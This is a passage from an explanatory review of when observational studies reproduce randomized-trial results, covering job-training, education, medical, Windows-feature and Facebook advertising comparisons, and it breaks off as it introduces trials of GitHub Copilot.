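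The job-training data also failed a placebo test. Imbens and Xu treated 1975 earnings, which the program came too late to affect, as the outcome and adjusted for the other variables, including 1974 earnings. With the trial's controls as the comparison group, the estimated effect was roughly zero. With the survey men, every estimator gave a large negative effect, and trimming made the estimates steadier but did not bring them to zero. So trainees were already earning less before the program than survey men who looked the same on the other variables.

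The placebo test shows that adjusting for 1974 earnings and demographics was not enough to make the groups comparable. The main analysis also adjusts for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test cannot do, and this may have removed the difference that the test found. So the $1,911 match was not necessarily a fluke, but the test gives no reason to think that adding one more year of earnings made the groups comparable.

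Placebo tests went better in a second data set that Imbens and Xu examined, which covered people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. To see how winning affected later earnings, they compared 43 winners of big prizes and 194 winners of smaller ones with 259 players who won only a minor one-off prize. Chance decides which tickets win, but the groups could still differ because some people buy more tickets and because 49 percent of winners answered the survey, compared with 42 percent of the others. The data included six years of earnings before the win. Imbens and Xu adjusted for the earliest three and used the latest three as the placebo outcome, and the data passed the test. With only 43 big winners, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The lottery estimates are more believable than the job-training ones mainly because researchers know how people came to win.

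### How precise an answer the data allow

It may also have been unreasonable to expect these data to reproduce the trial's figure. A conventional confidence interval allows for chance, but assumes that the survey respondent matched to a trainee is a perfect stand-in. *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2018) widens the interval to cover the largest bias that imperfect matches could cause, given a limit that the researcher must set on how sharply average earnings can change between people with slightly different characteristics. In the job-training data, this possible bias accounts for a substantial part of the interval's width, even if unconfoundedness holds.

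Sampling error is also large. The trial's estimate of $1,794 has a 95 percent interval from about $550 to $3,000, and Dehejia and Wahba's matched estimate from the PSID, $1,691, had a standard error of $2,209. An estimate could easily land far from the benchmark even if every assumption held, or close to it even if unconfoundedness failed badly. The 185 trainees and the few survey men who resembled them may be too small a sample to recover the benchmark to within a few hundred dollars.

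Forty years of work on these data have separated two problems in LaLonde's estimates, poor overlap and a failure of unconfoundedness. Analysts can see poor overlap and repair it, but the repaired estimate applies to different people. Dropping the trainees without PSID counterparts moved the trial's own effect from $1,794 to $306. Analysts can't repair a failure of unconfoundedness in the same way. The assumption is more plausible when they have a longer record of past outcomes, when separate comparison groups agree, when a placebo test is passed, or when they know how people came to be exposed. Some later studies with better comparison groups did match their trials. But an analyst with only the survey data could not have confirmed that the CPS estimates were right and the PSID estimates wrong, because doing so required the trial's control group.

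## Which design features have brought observational estimates close to trials?

Observational estimates have come closest to trials when researchers understood how people came to be exposed and compared them with others who had been doing equally well beforehand. LaLonde had to rely on surveys designed for other purposes, but later researchers could often choose whom to compare and what to measure. Their results give some idea of which choices matter, though no single feature has worked every time.

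### Measuring where people started and why they chose

Adjusting for a variable removes selection bias only if the variable is related both to who uses a tool and to how they would do without it. In the simplest case, the bias from leaving a variable out is its effect on the outcome multiplied by the average difference in that variable between users and non-users. Suppose users of an AI assistant score half a point higher than non-users on a scale of keenness, and each point adds 2 tasks a week. Leaving keenness out inflates the estimate by 1 task a week. Adjusting for age would not help if users and non-users were equally old, however much age affected output. A pretest is useful because it reflects most of what will affect the later outcome, including traits that nobody thought to ask about.

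Shadish and colleagues designed their experiment to measure what students already knew and why they might choose one lesson over the other. They tested 445 psychology students on vocabulary and arithmetic, and asked how much they liked mathematics and literature, which they preferred, and how anxious mathematics made them. They also collected grades, personality scores and background details. They then randomly placed 235 students in the lottery arm and 210 in the choice arm, where 79 picked the mathematics lesson and 131 picked vocabulary. Each lesson lasted about 15 minutes. All the students took both final tests, so those in one lesson served as the comparison group for the other.

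| Estimated effect of the lesson | Mathematics (points out of 18) | Vocabulary (points out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery arm | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Choice arm, unadjusted | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Choice arm, propensity score from sex, age, marital status and race | 4.84 | 8.77 |
| Choice arm, propensity score from everything recorded | 3.72 | 8.15 |
| Choice arm, regression on the recorded variables | 3.85 | 8.21 |

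When participants chose their own lesson, the mathematics lesson looked 25 percent more effective than it was. Ordinary regression removed 84 percent of the gap between the self-selected and randomized estimates in mathematics and 94 percent in vocabulary, while adjusting for demographics alone removed only 17 and 30 percent. Preferring literature to mathematics correlated at 0.39 with choosing the vocabulary lesson and at −0.43 with the final mathematics score. Sex, age and marital status each had a correlation of less than 0.07 with the choice of lesson.

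A routine check would have missed the problem with the demographic adjustment, because the groups looked well balanced on the demographics afterwards. But 9 of the 25 recorded variables still had clearly different spreads in the two groups, compared with 8 before any adjustment and 3 after adjusting for everything. A researcher who had recorded only the demographics could not have detected this.

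Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *The Importance of Covariate Selection in Controlling for Selection Bias in Observational Studies*, used the same experiment to find out which variables reduced the bias. The students' motivation to study one subject or avoid the other mattered most, especially for the mathematics result, followed by the pretests of ability. Steiner (2011) adds that these variables must be measured reliably. In the assistant example, suppose that within each group only 70 percent of the variation in the answers reflects real differences in keenness, and the rest is noise. Adjusting for the answers then removes 70 percent of the bias and leaves an error of 0.3 tasks.

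The percentages in this experiment are uncertain. Based on the published standard errors, the unadjusted gap is about 1.5 standard errors from zero in mathematics and 1.2 in vocabulary, so some of what the adjustments removed may have been chance. The setting was also unusually favorable. In a comment on Shadish and colleagues, the statistician Jennifer Hill pointed out that their design applies most directly to short, strong treatments with many informative variables and little missing data, whereas most of the programs she studied lasted months or years.

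Wilde and Hollister (2007) had no pretest scores when they checked observational estimates against a Tennessee trial that had randomly assigned kindergarten pupils to small or regular classes. They replaced the controls in 11 schools with pupils from other schools, matched on family background, the teacher's experience and the type of community. Pooled across the schools, the observational estimate was a gain of 17.8 percentile points, 40 percent higher than the trial's 12.7. Weidmann and Miratrix report that the errors for individual schools ranged from −2.6 to 1.9 standard deviations.

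Adjusting for a pretest does not guarantee an accurate estimate, as LaLonde's estimates using a year of past earnings showed. Adjusting for more variables can even increase the bias. Suppose half the variation in who uses an assistant comes from server capacity, which is unrelated to ability, and part of the rest comes from unmeasured keenness. Adjusting for server capacity removes the half that causes no bias, which doubles the bias from keenness in a simple linear model. Analysts therefore need some idea of why each variable should be included.

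### Comparing people in the same place

People in the same place face the same employers and local economy, and researchers often collect their data with the same forms. If the comparison group comes from elsewhere, its outcomes can diverge from the exposed group's for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a factory closing in one city, which a questionnaire about individual backgrounds will not capture.

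Bloom, Michalopoulos and Hill (2005) used trials of US welfare-to-work programs to compare the control group at one welfare office with the control group at another, so any difference was bias. When both offices were in the same city, the groups' earnings did not differ detectably in Oklahoma City, Detroit or Riverside over the two years before random assignment or the five years after it, even without matching individuals. They did differ in Portland, the smallest site. When the offices were in different states, or in two different Michigan cities, the gaps were plain and none of ten kinds of statistical adjustment removed them. Bloom and colleagues were pessimistic about observational methods in general, but their comparisons within cities were much less biased than the others.

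A trial of home visits and child care for infants with low birth weight gives a similar result. The program raised scores on a vocabulary test by 6.4 points. Hill, Reiter and Zanutto (2004) replaced the trial's controls with children from a national survey. Matching on family background alone overstated the effect by about 4 points, and restricting matches to children in the same state reduced the error to about 2. One version that included the state among the matching variables gave 6.2, close to the trial's result, but other analyses using the same variables were less accurate.

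The English school programs complicate this account, because Weidmann and Miratrix drew their comparison schools from the whole country and still got estimates close to the trial results. Good records may have made up for the distance between schools. The matching used pupils' test results from age seven, four years of trends in each school's results, and many other school characteristics. The pool was also large enough that, in most of the trials, a typical school had more than 1,000 potential matches with a similar propensity score.

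Before matching, the trials' control schools scored 0.15 standard deviations below other schools on average, so a naive comparison would have made a typical program look harmful. After matching, and allowing for sampling error, the average bias was −0.007 standard deviations, and none of the 42 estimates was larger than 0.11 in either direction. Weidmann and Miratrix also reran the analysis 500 times with randomly chosen schools in place of each trial's controls, and found that the real estimates were no more spread out than chance could explain.

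The typical bias of 0.03 standard deviations is minor for a program that raises results by 0.2, but it would be more than half of an effect of 0.05. The school subject, the sample size and the remaining imbalance did not predict the size of the bias, so a researcher could not have identified the worst estimates in advance. Almost all the programs lasted less than a year and took up little teaching time, and Weidmann and Miratrix caution that more radical programs might attract schools that differ in unmeasured ways.

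Matching fails when there is no comparable group to match with. Weidmann and Miratrix describe a 2014 study by the economist Roland Fryer of a program deliberately placed in the worst-performing primary schools in the area. No comparable schools were left outside the program, so researchers could not have built a comparison group even with excellent records.

### Knowing the rule that decides who is exposed

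Sometimes an organization decides who gets a program by applying a cutoff to a score. A regression discontinuity design uses this rule to estimate the program's effect. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to everyone who scored below 60 on a skills test and to nobody else. The analyst fits one trend of output against score for people below the cutoff and another for people above it, then compares the two at 60:

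effect at the cutoff = (expected output approaching 60 from below) − (expected output approaching 60 from above)

If the lower trend reaches 9.5 tasks a week at the cutoff of 60 and the upper trend starts at 8.5, the estimated effect is 1 task a week. Unconfoundedness holds because the score alone decides who gets the assistant. Overlap fails because nobody with a score of 55 goes without it, so the analyst has to extend both trends to the cutoff. The estimate is valid if people just above and just below 60 would have had similar output without the assistant. This assumption is doubtful if staff know the rule and can adjust their scores to get on the side they prefer.

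*The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) combined 15 within-study comparisons of regression discontinuity designs with trials. In each comparison, both methods estimated the effect at the same cutoff. The average bias was very small, less than 0.01 standard deviations, but it comes from a small number of settings. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Within-Study-Comparisons Comparing Regression Discontinuity to Random Assignment* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2016), had 231 pairs of estimates from just 14 comparisons.

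Individual estimates can still differ widely from trial results. Aiken and colleagues (1998) studied a remedial writing class that a large US university required for students who scored below a cutoff on either of two admission tests. A trial among 108 students just below the cutoffs found that the class raised scores on an English test by 0.59 standard deviations. The regression discontinuity estimates were 0.49 for students admitted with one test and 0.32 for those admitted with the other. Each estimate used only about 120 students, so chance could easily explain the differences.

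Black, Galdo and Smith (2005) had far more data, from a Kentucky program that used a score to decide which unemployed people had to take part. Among people near the cutoff, the trial's estimate was a gain of about $1,350 in annual earnings, and four regression discontinuity methods gave between $715 and $1,350. The estimates agreed less when the analysis included people further from the cutoff, where the result depends more on modeling the shape of the trend correctly. Even a perfect estimate at the cutoff may not apply to people far from it, so in the firm's case it would reveal little about how much the weakest or strongest staff gain.

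A known rule can also help when it uses several variables. Mexico's PROGRESA program paid poor families to keep their children in school, and it used a set of recorded characteristics to decide which households were eligible. Diaz and Handa (2006) compared the trial's controls with poor children in a national survey. In the survey, 58 percent of those aged 13 to 16 were in school, compared with 48 percent of the controls. Adjusting for the characteristics the program had used lowered the survey figure to 48 percent. Adjusting only for common survey items, such as age, sex and the household head's schooling, removed little of the gap.

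### Following the outcome for a long time beforehand

A single pretest shows how well people were doing before exposure, but not whether they were already improving. With a long series of earlier measurements, an analyst can estimate each group's trend and project it forward. An interrupted time series measures the difference between the outcome and this projection once exposure begins. A comparative interrupted time series also measures that difference in an unexposed group over the same period and subtracts it.

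Suppose one team closed 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 tasks per person in four successive quarters, then started using an AI assistant and closed 11 in the next. On its earlier trend it would have closed 10, so it closed 1 more than expected. Another team, without the assistant, closed 7.5 in each of the first four quarters and 7.9 in the fifth, which is 0.4 above its trend. The comparative estimate is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Difference-in-differences using only the last quarter before adoption as the baseline would give (11 − 9.5) − (7.9 − 7.5) = 1.1, because it counts the first team's existing improvement as part of the assistant's effect. But if that improvement would have leveled off without the assistant, projecting the trend underestimates the effect.

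*Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combined 12 studies that checked this design against a stronger one. Ten used a randomized benchmark and two used a regression discontinuity. Depending on the analysis, the average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. Weidmann and Miratrix describe an Indiana school program for which time-series models also came close to the trial's result. The estimates varied somewhat by model, and an analyst without a trial would have to choose one without knowing which was right.

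Accounting for past outcomes also helped in a study of migration from Tonga to New Zealand, where a lottery decided who could move. McKenzie, Gibson and Stillman (2007) found that migration raised weekly income by NZ$274. Lottery applicants had already been earning NZ$56 a week more than neighbors who did not apply. Difference-in-differences came closer to the trial estimate than regression without earlier income, which was the least accurate method. But people reported their earlier income from memory, and the comparison group had only 60 households.

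A long record of earlier outcomes cannot correct for a new change that affects only one group. Bloom and colleagues had eight quarters of earlier earnings in the welfare-to-work trials, and their ten adjustments included models that let each person's earnings grow at a different rate. These models still failed to match the trial results when the offices being compared were in different states. The comparative design needs an unexposed group that would have gone through the same changes, so a long record and a local comparison group work best together.

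### Asking the question that the trial asked

In target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would have run, then follow its protocol as closely as they can in existing data. They specify who is eligible, which courses of action they are comparing, when follow-up starts, what the outcome is and which effect they want to estimate. This makes it harder to compare whatever groups happen to be in the database.

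Observational studies often go wrong in choosing when to start following people. Suppose 100 employees begin using an AI assistant. It adds 2 tasks a week for 60 of them and does nothing for the other 40, who soon stop using it. Comparing current users in a log with similar people who never tried the assistant would show a gain of 2 tasks a week. A trial that offered it to those 100 employees and followed all of them would find an average gain of 1.2. An emulation of that trial follows everyone from the day they start, including those who later stop. It also avoids grouping people by what they do later. If "users" means everyone who adopted the assistant within a year, an employee who left the firm in the second month had little time to adopt it, so the assistant will seem to make people stay.

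Even with a better protocol, people who start using a tool may differ in unmeasured ways from people who don't. Researchers can look for these differences by comparing the emulation with an actual trial. Dahabreh and colleagues show that if all the assumptions hold, the two should agree on the effect and also, among people of the same type, on the average outcomes with and without the tool. Suppose new staff in a trial close 9 tasks with an assistant and 8 without it, while similar staff in the logs close 11 and 10. The effect is 1 task in both, but the staff clearly differ or their work was measured differently. Dahabreh and colleagues knew of no project that had made this check systematically.

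Medical evidence suggests that agreement improves when an observational study closely emulates the trial. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which emulated drug trials with insurance claims, Heyard and colleagues traced nearly all of the disagreement beyond chance to three mismatches in design. In Wang and colleagues' review, 87 percent of pairs with closely matched designs showed no significant difference, and the overall figures imply about 68 percent for the rest. This contrast could be exaggerated if reviewers judge how close a design is after seeing the results, because a mismatch is easy to find in a pair that disagrees.

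REFLUX, the study of surgery for acid reflux, came close to an ideal emulation because its randomized and observational arms followed one protocol. Patients who chose surgery still differed greatly from those who chose medication, with heartburn scores more than a standard deviation apart. Patients had reported these symptoms and their general health beforehand, so Keele and colleagues could adjust for both. They tried 20 methods on two outcomes, general health and reflux-specific quality of life. Of the 40 estimates, 12 differed significantly from the trial's, mostly on quality of life.

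Simple propensity-score matching did worst, because it left the groups unbalanced on important symptoms. Adding a regression after the matching usually helped, though not in every software package. One of the three machine-learning methods missed the trial's effect on quality of life by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Another missed by nearly 0.15 but counted as a success because the difference was not statistically significant. All the methods used the same patients, so a researcher with good data and a protocol close to the trial's could still have gotten a wrong answer from a poor analysis. Keele and colleagues recommend using more than one method, which can reveal errors in the analysis but not unmeasured differences between the groups.

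### Are the published comparisons a selected set?

The record may look better than it should if researchers publish comparisons that succeed and drop those that fail. Another worry is that most comparisons come from education, job training and medicine, where records are unusually good and a trial was possible. In her comment on Shadish and colleagues, Hill noted the irony that observational methods matter most where nobody can run a trial, so this kind of research cannot check them there.

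Failures do get published. LaLonde's is the most famous paper in the field, and Weidmann and Miratrix cite three early reviews in which observational estimates often differed substantially from trials. But reviewers may discount failures by deciding afterwards that the observational study was badly designed. Agodini and Dynarski (2004) tried to reproduce the results of a trial of dropout prevention in 16 schools, using students from other states and from a national survey. They planned 128 analyses but could balance the groups in only 29, and even those did not agree with the trial. It is reasonable to blame the comparison groups, but a reviewer who excludes such studies for that reason, and would have kept them if their results had agreed with the trial, will overestimate the success rate.

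The English school results are less open to this objection. Weidmann and Miratrix fixed their method before estimating the bias, and they used every trial in a national archive that had the right test results, except two whose schools they could not identify, so they could not have picked the successes. However, their results come from primary schools in one country.

Gathering every trial and every observational study on a topic avoids selection, but Waddington, who reviews research of this kind, points out that the comparison is then indirect. The studies cover different people, places and versions of a program, so a gap between their average results may have little to do with randomization.

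More persuasive evidence comes from studies that varied one design feature and kept the rest of the setting the same. Shadish and colleagues came much closer to the trial result when they adjusted for their full set of variables than when they adjusted only for demographics, using the same students. Diaz and Handa found the same pattern with Mexican families. In the welfare-to-work trials, comparison groups from offices in the same city gave more accurate estimates than those from offices in different states. Selective publication could inflate the overall success rate without producing these contrasts, although researchers may also be more willing to report contrasts that make sense to them.

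The objection therefore weakens a general claim such as "good observational studies usually match trials" more than it weakens the case for particular features. It also limits the settings to which the numbers apply. A typical bias of 0.03 standard deviations for schools that adopt a chess program is not an estimate of the bias for people who take up an AI tool. Schools have last year's scores on nearly the same test, but a firm may have no comparable measure of what its staff produced before they had the tool. Evidence from software and advertising is closer to the case of AI tools.

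| Feature | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretests and reasons for choosing | Shadish and colleagues: regression removed 84 to 94 percent of the gap; a propensity score from demographics removed 17 to 30 percent | Brief lessons for students; noisy measures leave bias behind |
| Comparison group from the same place | Bloom and colleagues: no detectable gap in three of four local comparisons | Failed across states; Weidmann and Miratrix did well with national matches and rich records |
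| Known assignment rule | Chaplin and colleagues: average bias below 0.01 standard deviations in 15 comparisons | Applies at the cutoff; single estimates can be far off |
| Long series before exposure | *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*: average bias from −0.01 to 0.042 standard deviations in 12 studies | Depends on the projected trend; new events can affect one group only |
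| Emulating the trial's protocol | Wang and colleagues: no significant difference in 87 percent of closely matched pairs | Unmeasured differences remain; 12 of 40 REFLUX estimates differed significantly from the trial |

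## Do very large digital logs remove the bias?

Very large logs have removed the bias for some outcomes but left most of it for others, even when both were measured on the same devices in the same two weeks. Logs improve on the surveys LaLonde used because they cover far more people and measure users and non-users in the same way. But companies mostly record what they need to run their systems, which may not include why somebody started using a product. Software and advertising firms run enough trials to measure how much bias this leaves.

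### A Windows feature released in two ways

Some months before December 2022, Microsoft added a Windows feature that people could turn on in their settings, though few did. In the first two weeks of that month, Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6 percent of 435,170 devices and withheld the option from the rest. Young and Dillon compared this trial with a second sample of 445,286 devices over the same two weeks, in which 4.5 percent had the feature because their users had opted in. Microsoft masked the feature and the outcomes to publish the data.

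The recorded variables included how long each device was in use, how much time its user spent in each browser, the user's past engagement, the main kind of use (such as gaming or programming), the region, the manufacturer and some technical specifications. There was no pretest of either outcome.

People who opted in were heavier users. Their devices averaged 54 hours of use over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others, and 69 percent were in the "highly engaged" group, compared with 45 percent. Heavy users have more chances both to come across a new option and to run into performance problems.

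### Trimming and tuning

One outcome was a general measure of device performance that the feature was not designed to change. These are the estimated effects on it, in the measure's own units:

| | Trial | Opt-in data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, all devices | 0.433 | 1.208 |
| Adjusted, all devices | 0.205 | 0.247 |
| Raw difference, after trimming | 0.309 | 0.552 |
| Adjusted, after trimming | 0.210 | 0.206 |

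Young and Dillon trimmed the sample by estimating each device's probability of opting in and dropping devices below 2.6 percent. This removed 33 percent of the devices without the feature and 8 percent of those with it, or 32 percent of the whole sample. They applied the same cutoff to the trial so that both estimates covered similar devices. Trimming removed about two-thirds of the gap between the raw opt-in difference and the trial's adjusted estimate, and a doubly robust method then removed the rest.

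The estimates of 0.206 and 0.210 are nearly equal, but they are too imprecise to rule out a large bias. Their standard errors are 0.056 and 0.077, so if the samples are independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.16 to 0.15. That interval includes biases of more than two-thirds of the effect. The estimates were imprecise even with hundreds of thousands of devices because the feature changed this outcome by only 0.03 standard deviations.

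The trial's own estimate also depended on adjustment, which cut it from 0.433 to 0.205. The devices that Microsoft gave the feature were busier than the rest, with 49.5 percent in the highly engaged group compared with 44.9 percent of the others. Young and Dillon judge that the trial passed the standard balance check, which compares such gaps with the spread among devices. But with about 11,500 treated devices, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1 percentage point. Something besides random assignment may have affected which devices got the feature, such as whether they were online to receive it. The benchmark therefore relies partly on the same recorded variables as the estimate it is meant to check.

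The result also depended on how well the analysts tuned their machine-learning models. Tuning means choosing a model's settings, such as how many times a decision tree may split the data, by testing its predictions on data not used to fit it. The best models, well-tuned boosted trees, explained about 13 percent of the variation in general performance. A poorly tuned neural network explained 3 to 4 percent and predicted who would opt in no better than chance.

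A model that predicts this badly gives every device roughly the same expected outcome and roughly the same probability of opting in, so weighting by those probabilities barely moves the estimate from the raw difference. Young and Dillon found that their worst-fitting models did no better than the raw difference, even though the data contained enough information to recover the benchmark.

A random forest with default settings did much worse, estimating an effect of −55.4, with a standard error of 83.9, when the trial's estimate was 0.21. The cause was unstable weights. Each opt-in device is weighted by the inverse of its predicted probability of opting in, so a device with a predicted probability of 0.0001 counts as 10,000 devices and can dominate the estimate.

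After trimming, even plain linear regression had a confidence interval that included the trial's estimate, so flexible models were not essential here. Boosted trees with default settings predicted nearly as well as tuned ones. Results varied across random splits of the data by less than the standard error, and Young and Dillon averaged 50 versions of each model to reduce this variation. An analyst can trim, tune and average without a trial.

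### The outcome the feature was meant to change

The same methods failed on the other outcome, a yes-or-no measure of performance that the feature targeted. The best observational methods estimated that the feature reduced the probability of a "yes" by 54 percent, while the trial found a 43 percent reduction. Adjustment barely changed the estimate from the raw difference.

Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded variable that affected both opting in and this outcome. The raw figures give some idea of what it might be. In both samples, 98.6 percent of devices without the feature had a "yes". With the feature, the share was 60.1 percent in the trial and 45.4 percent among devices whose users had opted in.

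If the feature had the same effect on everybody, the opt-in devices would have had a "yes" only about 84 percent of the time without it, surprisingly far below the 98.6 percent among other devices. It seems more likely that the feature had a bigger effect on the devices of people who chose it. The opt-in group included only people who had turned the feature on earlier and kept it on throughout the two weeks, so it left out anyone who had tried it and switched it off.

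In that case, 54 percent might be roughly right as the effect on the treated but wrong as a forecast of the effect if Microsoft gave everyone the feature. No adjustment could distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody had recorded why some people kept the feature.

The observational data were more useful for ranking devices. Among the groups Young and Dillon compared, the trial's estimates of the fall in the probability of a "yes" ranged from 0.23 to 0.46. The opt-in data put the groups in the same order, but gave estimates of 0.41 to 0.56. Microsoft could have used the opt-in data to find the devices the feature affected most, but would have overstated the smallest effect by more than 80 percent.

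### Warning signs without the trial

A standard sensitivity check would have made the incorrect estimate, the one for the targeted outcome, look robust. The check measures how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. For the targeted outcome, it would have to explain about 75 percent of the remaining variation in both the outcome and who opted in. For general performance, where the estimate matched the trial, 1.3 percent would have been enough.

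The check gave these results because it compares the estimate with zero. The trial found that the feature moved the targeted outcome by 3.6 standard deviations, and the observational estimate was 4.5. No plausible missing variable could have created the whole effect, but a missing variable could make the size wrong without doing so. Suppose the feature is worth its cost only if it reduces the outcome by at least 50 percent. The observational estimate would justify the feature but the trial would not, and a check against zero doesn't test whether the effect reaches that threshold. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against other values, such as the cost of the treatment.

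Even a check on the size of the bias would have been too optimistic if the analyst had assumed that the missing variable was only as influential as the recorded ones. Young and Dillon calculated that a missing variable as influential as total device use, the strongest recorded variable for general performance, would have moved the estimated fall in the targeted outcome only from about 0.53 to 0.52. The actual error was around ten times as large as that change.

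A better clue was that the recorded variables barely predicted the targeted outcome. Among devices with the feature, the best model scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. So when adjustment hardly changed the estimate, this was weak evidence that there was little selection bias, because the variables may have missed its causes.

Poor prediction does not prove bias, since an outcome can vary for reasons unrelated to who opts in. But the analyst could also have seen that the data had no pretest, and that the product team had supplied its standard set of variables rather than choosing them for this feature or outcome. Together these facts would have justified treating the 54 percent as a rough figure, though the analyst could not have told from them whether it was too high or too low.

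Young and Dillon also ran a placebo test that compared devices without the feature in the two samples, and found no detectable difference in either outcome. This supports using the trial as a benchmark for the opt-in data. But the placebo test could not have detected the problem with the targeted outcome, because it left out the people who had opted in.

### Advertising on Facebook

Advertising is a harder case, because the platform decides who sees an ad partly by predicting who will buy. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) studied 15 US campaigns that ran as randomized trials on Facebook in 2015, with 2 million to 140 million users in each. Facebook assigned users at random to a test group that could see the ad or a control group that could not, and some people in the test group never saw it. To imitate an ordinary campaign,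 the researchers ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with similar people in that group who had not.

People who see a Facebook ad differ from people who don't for several reasons. Someone has to visit Facebook to see the ad, and people who are online more also buy more online. As a campaign goes on, the delivery system shows the ad more to users it predicts are likely to respond. Competing advertisers may also outbid the campaign for particular users, such as mothers, who then appear in the unexposed group more often.

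Gordon and colleagues' estimates of the percentage increase in purchases were off by a factor of three in half of the campaigns, whichever method they used. Most errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates. The researchers also simulated a missing variable strong enough to remove the bias. In some campaigns, this variable had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined.

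Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 variables. The variables included people's interests, their activity on Facebook, up to a month of their earlier actions on the advertiser's site, and Facebook's estimate of how likely each person was to respond to the ad. The researchers used propensity-score matching and double machine learning, a doubly robust method that fits flexible models on part of the data and applies them to the rest.

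They measured each campaign's lift, which is the number of extra actions among people who saw the ad, as a percentage of the number they would have taken without it. The median lifts were:

| Action | Trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

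The medians understate the errors in individual campaigns, because some estimates were too high and others too low. For final steps such as purchases, the typical error with double machine learning was 57 percentage points in either direction. The adjusted estimate was closer to the trial result than the raw comparison was in roughly four-fifths of cases, but the adjustment removed at least 80 percent of the bias in only 20 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the kind of action.

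Both methods were more accurate when a campaign looked for new customers than when it targeted people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. They were also more accurate when a larger share of the test group had not seen the ad, which gave them more people to compare with those who had. Even in these campaigns the average error was large, so choosing the right kind of campaign would not have made the estimates reliable.

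Gordon and colleagues attribute the bias more to the data than to the models. Each opportunity to show an ad has its own auction. For someone to see the ad, it has to enter and win an auction, and the person has to scroll far enough. Facebook's records described most users as they were on the Sunday before the campaign, and ad platforms usually don't keep the details of each auction. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a separate bidding system that kept these details and recovered a trial's result. This is only one study, on a simpler platform, but its result fits their explanation.

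### Sharing links with friends

Another Facebook study produced an observational estimate much closer to its trial's result because it had records of nearly the same behavior from earlier. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether seeing a friend share a link makes people share it themselves. Friends have similar interests, so they often share the same things without influencing each other.

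For a small random share of combinations of a user and a link, Facebook hid friends' posts of that link from the user. People shared 0.130 percent of the links they saw a friend share and 0.019 percent of those that Facebook hid, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the hidden cases with 677 million cases in which the user had not seen a friend share the link for ordinary reasons. The estimate depended heavily on which variables they adjusted for:

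| Adjusted for | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| Trial | 6.8 |
| Nothing | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | about 22 |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 |
| All of these and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| Everything | 7.4 |

A count of how often someone had shared links from the same website in the previous six months removed more of the bias than thousands of variables about other websites. The count works much like a pretest. Adding those variables to the count brought the estimate within 10 percent of the trial's.

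Adjustment worked only where people had a history to record. For the previously least popular fifth of websites, it made little difference, and all the observational estimates were similarly biased. A newly released AI tool poses the same problem if nobody has used anything like it before.

The large effect also made the final estimate look better. After adjusting for all the variables, Eckles and Bakshy still underestimated how often people would share a link without seeing a friend's post by about 9 percent. That error hardly matters when the post makes sharing almost seven times as likely. But if an ad raises purchases by 5 percent, underestimating the purchases people would have made anyway by 9 percent makes the increase look like 15 percent. A usable estimate of an ad's effect therefore requires a much more accurate adjustment than a usable estimate of the effect of a friend's post.

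### What a larger log can and cannot buy

The most obvious benefit of a larger log is precision, but precision can make a biased estimate more misleading. Suppose 5 million people see an ad and 1.05 percent of them buy the product, when 1 percent would have bought it anyway. The true lift is 5 percent. Suppose another 1.5 million people look the same in the records but did not see the ad. They spent less time online that month, so only 0.85 percent of them buy. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated lift of 24 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 21 to 26 percent. With a thousandth as many people, the interval would be too wide for anyone to rely on the estimate.

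A large log also makes it easier to find comparable people. After trimming, the Windows data still had about 15 devices without the feature for every device with it, whereas Dehejia and Wahba had only a few dozen men in their survey data who resembled the job trainees. A large sample also lets flexible models fit complicated relationships between the recorded variables and the outcome. This helps when the data capture the important reasons for adopting a tool in some form, as the Windows data did with heavy use when the outcome was general performance.

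Adding more records to a log can't show why people chose to use a tool if nobody recorded their reasons, and adding more variables helps only if some of them reflect those reasons. A few well-chosen questions, like those Shadish and colleagues asked about students' preferences, may reduce the bias more than thousands of routine variables. A software company could ask people why they want a new feature, but it would also have to ask similar questions of people who don't turn it on, because otherwise the analyst would have nothing to compare the answers with.

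## What happens when an AI tool's effect is estimated both ways?

Researchers have rarely estimated an AI tool's effect with both a randomized trial and observational data. When they have, the observational estimate has sometimes been higher and sometimes lower. For a coding assistant, difference-in-differences gave a much smaller gain than randomized trials on the same programmers. Among social scientists, the difference in output between those who adopted coding agents on their own and their colleagues was larger than the increase from free access in a trial. In both cases, something other than selection bias could explain why the estimates differ.

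### Three trials of GitHub Copilot

The nearest thing to a within-study comparison of an AI tool involves GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 suggested code as a programmer typed. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed trials that three companies ran while deciding how widely to adopt Copilot. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, pieces of finished code that a developer submits for review.

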